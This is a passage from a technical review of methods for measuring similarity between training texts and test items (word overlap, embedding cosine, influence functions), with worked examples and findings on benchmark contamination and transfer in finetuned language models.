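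The table's rows are in order of effect, which falls at each row for Llama-2 7B, but no one measured the distances beforehand, so the table is not a curve of effect against distance. Jaccard similarity would predict only part of the order. For example, when one of the paper's templates, "In [COUNTRY], the overwhelming majority of educators are male", is filled in for Italy and compared with "Teacher from Italy: Male", the two texts share two of 11 words, or 0.18. Each of the three changes leaves one shared word out of 12, or 0.08. Jaccard therefore correctly puts the full wording first but ties the other versions, whose effects differ by a factor of three. BM25 might do better, because a particular country's name probably occurs in fewer of the training texts than "male" does, so losing it would lower the score more.

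The other models do not follow the same order. In GPT-3 175B the effect was larger when Meinke and Evans tested capital cities than when they removed country names from the descriptions, and in Llama-2 13B the capital-city test had the second-largest effect. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the average for the full wording in GPT-3 175B was 0.52 over eight runs but 0.69 over a set of four. That difference is as large as the one between the model's first two rows, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.35 for Llama-2 7B may also be noise. The safest conclusion is that removing a shared keyword weakened the effect in these three models, but the ways of removing it can't be reliably ranked.

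The remaining effect shows that shared words are not the whole cause. When "men" replaces "male", the description never contains the word whose probability the test measures. The model has to connect the two words through something it learned earlier, as it does with Rome and Italy. The original descriptions also show that word overlap can't explain everything. About half of those for a mostly male country said that almost all teachers were men, and the rest said that almost none were women. Those for a mostly female country swapped the sexes. Both sets therefore mentioned each sex about equally often and would have nearly the same lexical score, yet they moved the model in opposite directions. In another variant, Meinke and Evans put the teacher's name before the gender in the profiles, so the model usually had to choose a gendered name before it reached "Male" or "Female". The effect in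 Llama-2 7B was still 0.87 nats.

Shared words were not always enough either. In a third set of experiments, GPT-3 175B learned to write weather reports and was given descriptions of a particular month as almost entirely sunny or rainy. The effect was 0.34 nats, and about the same when sunny and rainy months alternated. When years alternated, it was −0.01 ± 0.22 over only four runs. A small effect is therefore possible, but not one as large as that for months.

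None of this is evidence against distance measures in general. "Men" and "male" are different words with close meanings, so a measure that places them near each other might account for much of what Jaccard similarity misses.

### How lexical scores go wrong

Paraphrase makes related texts look distant. "Any advice for an inflamed ear?" has a Jaccard similarity of 2/13 (0.15) with the test question, far below the elbow question's 0.64. *CHIMERA* (2026), which introduces a set of machine-written reasoning questions, reports that they share almost no sequences of eight or 13 words with two benchmarks, and concludes that contamination probably does not explain the gains from training on them. Such scores are good evidence against copying, but word-matching filters miss semantic duplicates. This failure shows up when low-scoring texts still change the tested behaviour, or when rewording a training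 text lowers its score but not its effect.

A higher score on a measure less tied to exact words is a reason to look for paraphrases, but it doesn't prove there are any. Zhao and colleagues compared chess questions with lesson subtitles. The best match averaged 0.10 when they weighted shared words by rarity and 0.43 when they used patterns of co-occurring words. They attribute the higher figure to topic, since the test and the lessons cover the same 12 openings. Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, so someone has to read the matched pairs.

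Translation is a more extreme case. A German version of the ear question would share almost no words with the English one, yet contamination can cross languages, as the title of *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) states. The sign of this failure is that scores split by language, with every foreign text near zero except for matching names and numbers. Translating a sample and scoring it again will show how much overlap the difference in language hid.

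Negation causes the opposite error, making texts with opposite meanings look almost identical. Adding "not" to a sentence of 20 different words lowers its Jaccard similarity with the original only to 20/21. The error shows up when texts with nearly equal scores push behaviour in opposite directions, as the two sets of teacher descriptions did. Researchers can check for it by grouping texts by the behaviour each text recommends before relating score to effect.

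Word order causes a similar error. "Advise on ears, never on chairs" and "Advise on chairs, never on ears" contain the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. They share four of their six distinct adjacent word pairs, or 0.67, but no sequence of three words. A score that drops sharply as $n$ increases suggests that the texts share vocabulary but not statements. Light editing can cause the same drop by breaking up long sequences, so researchers need to read the matches before dismissing them.

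Shared templates caused the misleading result in the running example, and they are common in machine-written training data. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for selecting training questions, checked its source documents and development questions against the finetuning data of an Olmo 3 model. It found no text with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more, and the sequences that did match were stock phrases from one family of textbook exercises, such as the standard description of a voltammetry experiment. Templates are a likely cause when the same few sequences account for the matches with many different texts. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a pretraining dataset, removes common words, boilerplate and exam instructions before looking for 13-word matches. This helps when the template is irrelevant, but in a chat experiment the template needs the same caution as the system prompt, and researchers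 should report scores with and without the template.

### When to start with lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the right first step when the main concern is copying or light editing. It takes little enough compute to run on billions of documents, and unlike an embedding similarity, it comes with a list of the matched words that anyone can check. It is also known to be related to benchmark scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) judged n-gram measures by that relation across 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that contamination may raise scores much more than developers had reported.

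Lexical overlap is a good first step when the training texts share one language and one format, because differences in score are then less likely to come from the template. For a mixture of chats and descriptions, a sensible start is to compute containment over sequences of about five words to find copies, and BM25 to find texts that share rare words. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for generating training data, combines five-word matching with an embedding search, so texts that the word filter misses get a second check.

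Researchers can use high lexical scores to choose which texts to read, but a low score rules out little beyond copying. They should still keep the lexical scores when they move on to embeddings or influence, because a measure that takes more compute is only worth using if it predicts transfer better than BM25 does.

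## Measuring embedding similarity

Researchers use embedding similarity to detect relations that word counts miss, such as the one between "men" and "male". The method finds many reworded copies of test items that word-matching filters let through. But shared words also affect the similarity scores, which are hard to interpret until a researcher has calibrated them.

### How a text becomes a vector

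*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a benchmarking guide, defines an embedding model as one that converts a piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Many embedding models are language models that their developers have retrained for this purpose. Such a model first computes a vector for every token, and this vector also reflects other tokens in the text. It then reduces the token vectors $h_1$ to $h_T$ to a single vector, usually in one of two ways:

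$$h_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_{\text{last}}=h_T$$

A text's embedding can be the average of all its token vectors or just the final one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that averaging generally worked better for ordinary language models at telling a paraphrase from a text that merely shared words. For a dedicated embedding model, the safest choice is the method its developers trained it with.

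Training also determines which texts count as close. Developers typically train the model on pairs of texts, adjusting its parameters to bring the vectors of similar texts together and push those of dissimilar texts apart. A model trained to match questions with answers might place the question about the infected ear near a passage on ear drops. A model trained on paraphrases would be more likely to place it near "Any advice for an inflamed ear?" Both kinds of closeness could be useful.

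### Cosine similarity

The usual comparison between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

To get the numerator, multiply the vectors number by number and add up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

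Suppose a model's embeddings had only two dimensions, and it gave the ear question the vector (3, 4), the elbow question (5, 12) and the chair question (12, 5). The vectors have lengths 5, 13 and 13.

| Comparison with the ear question | Numerator | Denominator | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow question | 3×5 + 4×12 = 63 | 5×13 = 65 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Chair question | 3×12 + 4×5 = 56 | 5×13 = 65 | 0.86 | 31° |

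Doubling the chair vector to (24, 10) would leave its cosine at 0.86. If we first scale every vector to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so cosine and straight-line distance rank texts in the same order. Real embeddings have many more than two dimensions. The 24 models compared in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) range from 384 dimensions to 4,096.

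### From embedding a corpus to judging the matches

The first step is to choose an embedding model. Public leaderboards rank models by their average score across many tasks, but *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* advises picking one whose training objective and limits suit the task. One limit that is easy to overlook is input length. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical exam questions, used a small embedding model that reads at most 256 tokens, which cut off the ends of 229 of the longest questions.

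The researcher then splits long training texts into pieces the model can read, embeds each piece once and stores the vectors. The same model embeds each test item, and a search returns the training texts with the highest cosines. Finally, someone has to read a sample of the matches, because a high cosine doesn't show what the two texts have in common. A language model can do most of this reading if people have labelled enough pairs to estimate its error rates. The sample should include pairs with middling scores as well as the top matches, so that the researcher can see at what scores the texts stop being related.

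### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this whole procedure to the training data of Olmo 3. Their embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, ranked second on a major leaderboard at the time. They split the sampled pretraining data and the full finetuning data into pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens, and compared each benchmark item with about 350 million texts. For the two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they kept the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarities. From these they took either the top 100 or a random 100 for each item and each of five training datasets.

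Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate. A training text qualified if it posed the same task as the test item, posed a harder task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. One MBPP task, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The model matched it with the task of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, although the two statements look quite different.

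For MBPP, the judge was told to compare tasks and ignore solutions. It therefore matched a task about the volume of a sphere with a one-line function that returns the wrong volume because it uses integer division, which turns 4/3 into 1. A semantic duplicate in this sense is close to the test item's input, but its output can be wrong.

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 items by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent or nearly identical. It did worst when the training task contained the test task as a special case, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce these errors.

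They conclude that their counts of duplicates are lower bounds. This is plausible where duplicates are common, but less certain where they are rare. Among 1,000 pairs with ten true duplicates, a false-alarm rate of 5% would add about 50 false duplicates, while the judge could miss at most ten true ones. The actual false-alarm rate for very dissimilar pairs must have been lower, since the judge accepted fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine below about 0.35.

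The share of pairs that were duplicates rose steeply between cosine similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8, so even in the highest band 15–40% of pairs were not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6. That range applies to programming tasks and their embedding model, and may not suit a search for chats about blackmail.

Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among the texts closest to it, as did most CodeForces problems. Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The best single filter, which matches strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.57%. They missed so many because the two texts often stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. This was true of 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of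 a sample of MBPP pairs.

### Finetuning on duplicates and on similar non-duplicates

To test whether duplicates affect a model, Spiesberger and colleagues also ran finetuning experiments with MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries to solve. They split each benchmark in half, finetuned the chat version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. The duplicates included exact copies and machine-written variants, and a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote step-by-step solutions for them. For comparison, they finetuned other copies of the model on the non-duplicate corpus texts with the highest cosines to the benchmark.

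| Training texts | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Most similar non-duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

*Accuracy in percent. Ranges cover several ways of writing the duplicates or, in the last row, two sources of similar texts. Single figures are not split by half.*

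The MuSR results are the clearest. Each mystery comes from a logic tree, so the researchers could write a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with changes to branches that didn't affect the answer. Training on any of these variants raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies, and the unseen half of MuSR improved as much as the seen half. Training on the most similar non-duplicates gave almost no gain. Accuracy stayed flat on the control benchmark, a second set of detective puzzles, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control, where guessing gives about 24%.

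On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped both halves, but paraphrased puzzles barely helped, leaving accuracy on the seen half at 39.2%, slightly above the starting point. Combining paraphrasing with shuffled clues and substituted categories, such as shapes for colours, lowered accuracy to 28.0%, and the most similar non-duplicates lowered it to 22.9%. These non-duplicates were mostly much easier puzzles of the same type, so the model may have learned solutions too short for the hard ones. That would mean the non-duplicates were close to the test in their inputs but not in their outputs. Olmo 3 had also already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles, which makes the difference between the halves hard to interpret.

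MBPP gave a third pattern. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected if the model mostly memorised answers. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems used as the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%, whereas exact copies lowered it to 49.2%. But the semantic duplicates differed from the copies in more than wording, because the prompt used to generate them specified a different algorithm or style and an explanatory comment above each line of code. The model might have learned something from those comments that was useful beyond MBPP.

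In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed a smaller share of duplicates into ordinary finetuning data. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training texts for a given test item. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR, using the 500 reworded puzzles mentioned earlier.

| Unseen MuSR items after ten passes | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
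|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The "natural" rate is also uncertain. Over 350 million texts, it would imply about 140,000 duplicates of one MBPP problem, but the paper's appendix mentions tens to a hundred. The lower figure may count only the matches that the judge checked. MuSR itself had no duplicates in the data searched.

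### The missing middle of the scale

Taken at face value, these results are evidence that cosine similarity does not predict transfer smoothly. If it did, the most similar non-duplicates should have produced at least some of the benefit of a duplicate, but they produced almost none on MuSR and hurt performance on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains.

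The MuSR experiment hardly tested the middle of the scale, because its most similar corpus text had a cosine of only about 0.4. If gains were proportional to cosine, texts at 0.4 would give at most 40% of the 21-point gain from exact copies, or about 8.5 points. The two sets of similar texts changed accuracy by +2.6 and −0.7 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. This is some evidence against a proportional relation, but it doesn't show whether only duplicates help or whether gains begin once cosine passes 0.5.

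The duplicates and the similar texts also differed in more than similarity. The similar texts came from the datasets used to turn the base version of Olmo 3 into the chat version, so the model had already trained on them and may have learned little from seeing them again. The duplicates came with new solutions from a strong teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5. Replacing it with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini reduced MuSR accuracy after finetuning from about 86–87% to 81–83%. The paper describes such solutions only for the duplicates. A fairer test would use newly written non-duplicates with cosines from 0.5 to 0.9, all with solutions from the same teacher.

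The equal gains on the two halves of MuSR are also compatible with a distance measure, even though only the seen items have copies in the training set. The same generator produced all the mysteries, so the unseen ones are probably close to the training texts too. A researcher would have to compute the cosines between the two halves to settle this.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on texts with higher similarity scores. Their exercises for unfamiliar code libraries had average best-match cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 with the test problems, and at most about 1% of the exercises called exactly the same set of library functions as any test problem. Training on them raised one model's success rate for one library from 23.4% to 48.0%. Exercises for a different library, in a comparable format, left the rate at 23.6%, so practice with the format does not explain the gain. Texts that are similar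 to the test without copying it can therefore have a large effect.

Within their training set, however, greater similarity brought no extra benefit. Removing the most similar 8% of exercises left the success rate at 46.6%, compared with 46.8% after removing the same number at random. For a second model, the figures were 32.3% and 32.4%. This could mean that similarity stops mattering once texts cover the right library, or that the remaining exercises made up for the loss. These points and the MuSR result can't reliably be joined into one curve from 0.4 to 0.8, because the two studies used different embedding models, and a cosine of 0.6 in one need not correspond to 0.6 in the other.

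### The pull of shared words

Embeddings can place texts that share no words close together, but shared words still affect the distance. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences, each containing an original, a paraphrase in other words, and a distractor that kept most of the original's words but changed the meaning. A model passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Dedicated embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only a property or a relation. In one such set, the original described a motorcycle parked inside a building and the distractor described one parked outside.

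Changes like these matter in experiments on behaviour, where one word often determines which behaviour a text recommends. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that treats two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity is above a fixed cutoff. One such check was meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It caught none of 56 altered instructions, because its cutoff was 0.60 and all of them scored at least 0.83. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness had a cosine of 0.96 with an instruction to give it to them. The check did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

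Frias attributes much of the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully means replacing most of its words. In the audit's examples, reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. Every reversal scored higher than every restatement in 13 of the 18 combinations of task and embedding set-up that Frias tested.

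That comparison made embeddings look worse than they are. Among pairs with about the same word overlap, the two best set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time, where chance is 50%. Others, including the one in the audited software, were close to chance. These percentages are rough because the test set had only 80 pairs, all by one author. It appears that some embeddings represent the reversal, but that a large difference in wording can outweigh it.

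Numbers cause similar trouble. Opitz and Michail tested whether embedding models order physical quantities correctly. In two popular models, 2.5 metres was closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point. Across 24 models, an average of 68% of comparisons were ordered correctly, where chance is 50%. Larger models did no better, so a model's size is a poor reason to trust its embeddings for test items about doses, prices or arithmetic.

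Sensitivity to shared words is a clear error when the aim is to find semantic duplicates, but some of it may be useful for predicting transfer, because language models respond to shared words too. Rizwan and colleagues inserted new facts into a model by editing its parameters directly, then tested it on prompts about other facts. The model's most probable next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts that shared words with the edit and 49.3% of those that didn't. The gap is modest, and direct editing differs from finetuning, but the result suggests that a measure of meaning alone might miss some of the effects of training on other prompts.

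### Calibrating the scores

Every study computes cosine similarity with the same formula, but the scores have no common scale because each embedding model's training determines how far apart it places unrelated texts. Even within one embedding model, the baseline similarity between unrelated texts can differ by kind of text. *From Small to Large* measured this baseline by comparing language models' outputs with other questions chosen at random from the same benchmark. The average cosine was 0.10 for short answers and 0.21 for attempts to reconstruct the questions.

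Random pairs like these are the natural first step in calibration. If $s$ is the observed cosine and $s_0$ the average for random pairs, a simple rescaling is

$$s' = \frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

which gives 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical vectors. A raw cosine of 0.45 becomes 0.39 with a chance level of 0.10, but 0.30 with a chance level of 0.21. Inputs and outputs therefore need separate baselines, as do chats and documents.

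The next step is to score pairs whose relation is known. Frias's design, which varies meaning and wording independently, is easy to adapt to the running example. Each training text in the table is a chat to compare with the ear question and its helpful reply.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same behaviour** | "How can I treat an ear that's infected?", with advice | "Any remedy for otitis?", with advice |
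| **Opposite behaviour** | "How can I treat an ear that's infected?", with a refusal | "Any remedy for otitis?", with a refusal |

If cosine drops much more from left to right than from top to bottom, it is mainly measuring wording. Researchers should also write the same four combinations as descriptions, for instance a statement that questions about infected ears should be answered and one that they should be refused. Comparing the two formats shows how much of the score comes from the chat template. They also need ordinary unrelated texts and texts on the same topic that recommend no behaviour, because most of a training set will consist of these.

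With enough labelled pairs, a researcher can replace raw cosines with a measure that is easier to interpret, for example the share of pairs in each cosine band that a judge accepts. Spiesberger and colleagues have such a curve for programming tasks. A cosine from another model could then be compared with theirs by the share of duplicates each implies, as long as both studies define a duplicate in the same way. It is also useful to compare the embedding with plain word overlap. In *From Small to Large*, the embedding's advantage over word overlap was clearer for longer reconstructions than for short answers. For short answers, the embedding ranked a pair that the judge accepted above one it rejected 84–88% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the answer, compared with 79–88% for word overlap. For the reconstructions, the figures were 70–76% and 59–66%.

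Calibration can't repair a bad ranking because the rescaling formula leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A reversal that ranked above a paraphrase will still rank above it. Opitz and Michail tried a stronger correction, fitting separate weights for each dimension of the embedding to the true distances between quantities. On new pairs, this raised the share in the right order by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

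A correction may also work only on the texts used to fit it. Frias combined cosine and Jaccard similarity to tell faithful rewrites from altered ones, and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 75%. On pairs from a separate authoring session, balanced accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance, because wording and meaning were related differently there. Calibration pairs should therefore come from at least two writers or generating models, with one set held back to test the cutoff before it is applied to the training data.

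## Measuring a text's influence on the model's answer

Influence estimates how much the test loss would change if a training text were removed. It uses the gradients of the model trained on that text, whereas lexical overlap and embedding similarity compare texts without using that model. Influence can therefore detect a connection between texts with no words in common, and can give a negative score to a text that resembles the test but teaches the opposite. However, it takes far more computation, and because it comes from the trained model's own responses, it is a questionable way to explain how that model generalises.

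### From leaving out a text to a formula

The direct way to measure a text's influence is to remove it from the training set, retrain the model and compare the two models' test losses. This takes one retraining per text, which is impractical for a large training set. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model without retraining it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the standard formula as follows.

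Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on text $z$, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training texts. Now give one text $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

At $\epsilon=0$ nothing has changed. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the text's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

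Two quantities determine how the minimum moves in between. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ is a table with one row and one column per parameter, and it describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the minimum. The more sharply the loss curves, the less the minimum moves when a text is removed.

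At a minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating this condition at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Changing $\epsilon$ from 0 to $-1/n$ therefore shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)/n$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test item $z'$ gives the estimated change in the test loss:

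$$I(z,z')=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive score means that removing the text would raise the test loss, so the text helped. Many papers drop the factor $1/n$, and some reverse the sign.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts $y=\theta x$, and its loss on a point is half the squared error. The training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and the test point is (3, 3). The best fit is $\theta=8/6$, or about 1.33. It predicts 4 for the test point, so the test loss is 0.5. Without the third training point, the best fit is $\theta=1$, which predicts the test point perfectly, so removing (1, 3) changes the test loss by −0.5.

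To use the formula instead, note that the gradient on a point is $-x(y-\theta x)$. At the fitted value it is −5/3 for (1, 3) and 3 for the test point. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$ over the training points, which is 2. The estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 3\times\frac{1}{2}\times\left(-\frac{5}{3}\right)\approx-0.83$$

| Point removed | Exact change in test loss | First-order estimate |
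|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.22 | +0.17 |
| (2, 2) | +4.00 | +0.67 |
| (1, 3) | −0.50 | −0.83 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the one for (2, 2) is too small by a factor of six. The formula assumes that removing a point leaves the curvature unchanged, but (2, 2) supplies four of the six units of curvature, so removing it moves the fit three times as far as the formula predicts. The formula also treats the test loss as linear in $\theta$, which is the main source of error for (1, 3). The estimated shift in $\theta$ for that point is nearly right (−0.28 instead of −0.33), and putting it into the actual test loss would give a change of −0.49.

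The point (1, 3) is the only one that does harm, because it pairs the test point's output with a different input. A measure of output distance would still rank it closest to the test point.

The three estimates add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the training gradients cancel out at a minimum. The average influence over the whole training set is therefore zero for any fully trained model, which makes it uninformative. Researchers have to rank influence scores instead, or add them up over a chosen group of texts, such as all the descriptions.

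### Why influence is not a true distance

Influence is not a true distance, because it can be negative, can be nonzero between a text and itself, and can differ depending on which of two texts it is measured from.

Negative scores are useful for measuring distance. The elbow demonstration, for instance, is worded much like the question about the infected ear, but it teaches a refusal, so its influence on a reply that begins with "Sure" could be strongly negative. Here the size of the score indicates how closely the model connects the two texts, and the sign indicates whether the demonstration makes the reply more or less likely. A researcher who converts influence into a distance should therefore use the absolute value and record the sign separately.

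An exact copy of the test item need not have a high score. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, split influence into a product:

$$I(x,x')=L(x)\,S(x,x')\,L(x')$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between the training text $x$ and the test item $x'$, as measured by the model's responses to them, and each $L$ is how strongly the loss on that text reacts to a change in the model's output. If the model already predicts a text almost perfectly, that text's $L$ is close to zero, and so is its influence on everything, including a copy of itself. This may explain a result in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). For the second half of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential training text contained the full quotation, but its influence was only 0.009. For a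 passage from the Gettysburg Address, the most influential text had an influence of 0.452.

The formula gives the same result if the two texts trade places, as long as the same loss applies to both. It becomes directional when the test loss covers only the reply, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, and the training loss covers every token. Real finetuning can also be directional. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) did not use the formula, but finetuned a model on one example at a time and recorded the change in loss on the others. In a small image classifier, the effect of one example on another was roughly equal to the reverse effect. In Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, the effects were generally unequal, but the inequality did not follow logic, since learning that A belongs to B did not make the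 model favour "A belongs to B" over the converse.

### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Every application to language models therefore replaces it with something smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three such methods and ran a supplementary test of a fourth.

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Passes over the training texts to fit it |
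|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | 0 |
| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients | 1 |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | 1 |
| EK-FAC | The K-FAC matrices with re-estimated curvature | 2 |

Gradient similarity compares the two gradients directly, assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. It comes from TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over several checkpoints saved during training. Sindlinger and colleagues used only the last checkpoint.

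TrackStar estimates which gradient directions are common across the training texts and the test items, and gives those directions less weight, much as BM25 does with common words. But averages of gradient products only loosely approximate the real curvature of the loss.

K-FAC comes closer to the curvature. It uses gradients computed on outputs sampled from the model. The average products of these gradients equal a version of the Hessian without negative curvature. K-FAC then ignores connections between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals vary independently of the gradients at the layer's output, so two smaller matrices, one for the signals and one for the gradients, can replace the layer's full part of the Hessian. For example, one weight matrix in the smaller models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs. Its part of the Hessian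 would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have about 10 million between them. EK-FAC corrects the strength of the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests of grammatical patterns, this correction raised average precision by only 0.2 percentage points.

Fitting the curvature is no longer the main computational burden. The score also needs a gradient for every candidate text, and Grosse and colleagues point out that, for each test item, computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining. They tried keeping only the 10,000 texts that a variant of BM25 ranked highest, which misses any influential text that shares few words with the test item. They also tried compressing the gradients of many test items so that one pass over the texts could serve them all. Sindlinger and colleagues instead compressed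 each training gradient to 64 × 64 numbers per weight matrix and reused the stored result for every test item.

These choices affect the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues found, on a small sample of 16 test pairs per grammatical pattern, that two ways of compressing the training gradients agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Grosse and colleagues' batching method agreed with them much less, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75, although its precision was at most six points below the best.

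Influence scores also depend on which of the model's parameters are included. Many early studies used only the last layer to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argue that this layer handles features common to most texts, so large positive and negative influences cancel. When they retrained a small news classifier without the texts ranked as most helpful, its score for the right answer fell by 0.077 on average with first-layer rankings and by 0.016 with last-layer rankings. Their preferred method uses only the word embeddings, which are the first layer of a language model. Sindlinger and colleagues left out the embeddings, and Grosse and colleagues left out both the embeddings and the attention layers. Two studies that report "influence" may therefore be measuring changes in different parts of the model.

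### The assumptions behind the score

The derivation assumes that training reached a single, well-defined minimum. Developers rarely train language models that far, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, which make its inverse useless or misleading. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

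Damping also makes the score approximate a smaller adjustment to the finished model instead of retraining from scratch, as Grosse and colleagues explain. In this adjustment, training gives one text more weight but penalises changes to the model's other outputs and to its parameters. They checked EK-FAC against the adjustment, including in a language model with 810 million parameters, and found that it correlated with the results better than a plain product of gradients did. That check doesn't show how well the adjustment represents a full training run.

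Even exact retraining would be an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the measured effect of removing one text is very sensitive to randomness in training, and that removing texts one at a time can miss the effects of groups. Missing group effects is a serious problem for experiments on descriptions, which often include hundreds of paraphrases. Removing one paraphrase out of 200 may change almost nothing, because the other 199 contain the same information, although removing all 200 would change the behaviour. Researchers should therefore check the influence of such a set by removing it as a whole.

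Ruis and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed the finetuning texts with the highest EK-FAC influence and retrained the model. Accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell much further than when they removed the same number of texts at random or by gradient similarity. Damped, approximate scores can evidently still identify texts that matter as a group.

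### Word order and abstract similarity

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show what influence can detect that word counts can't.

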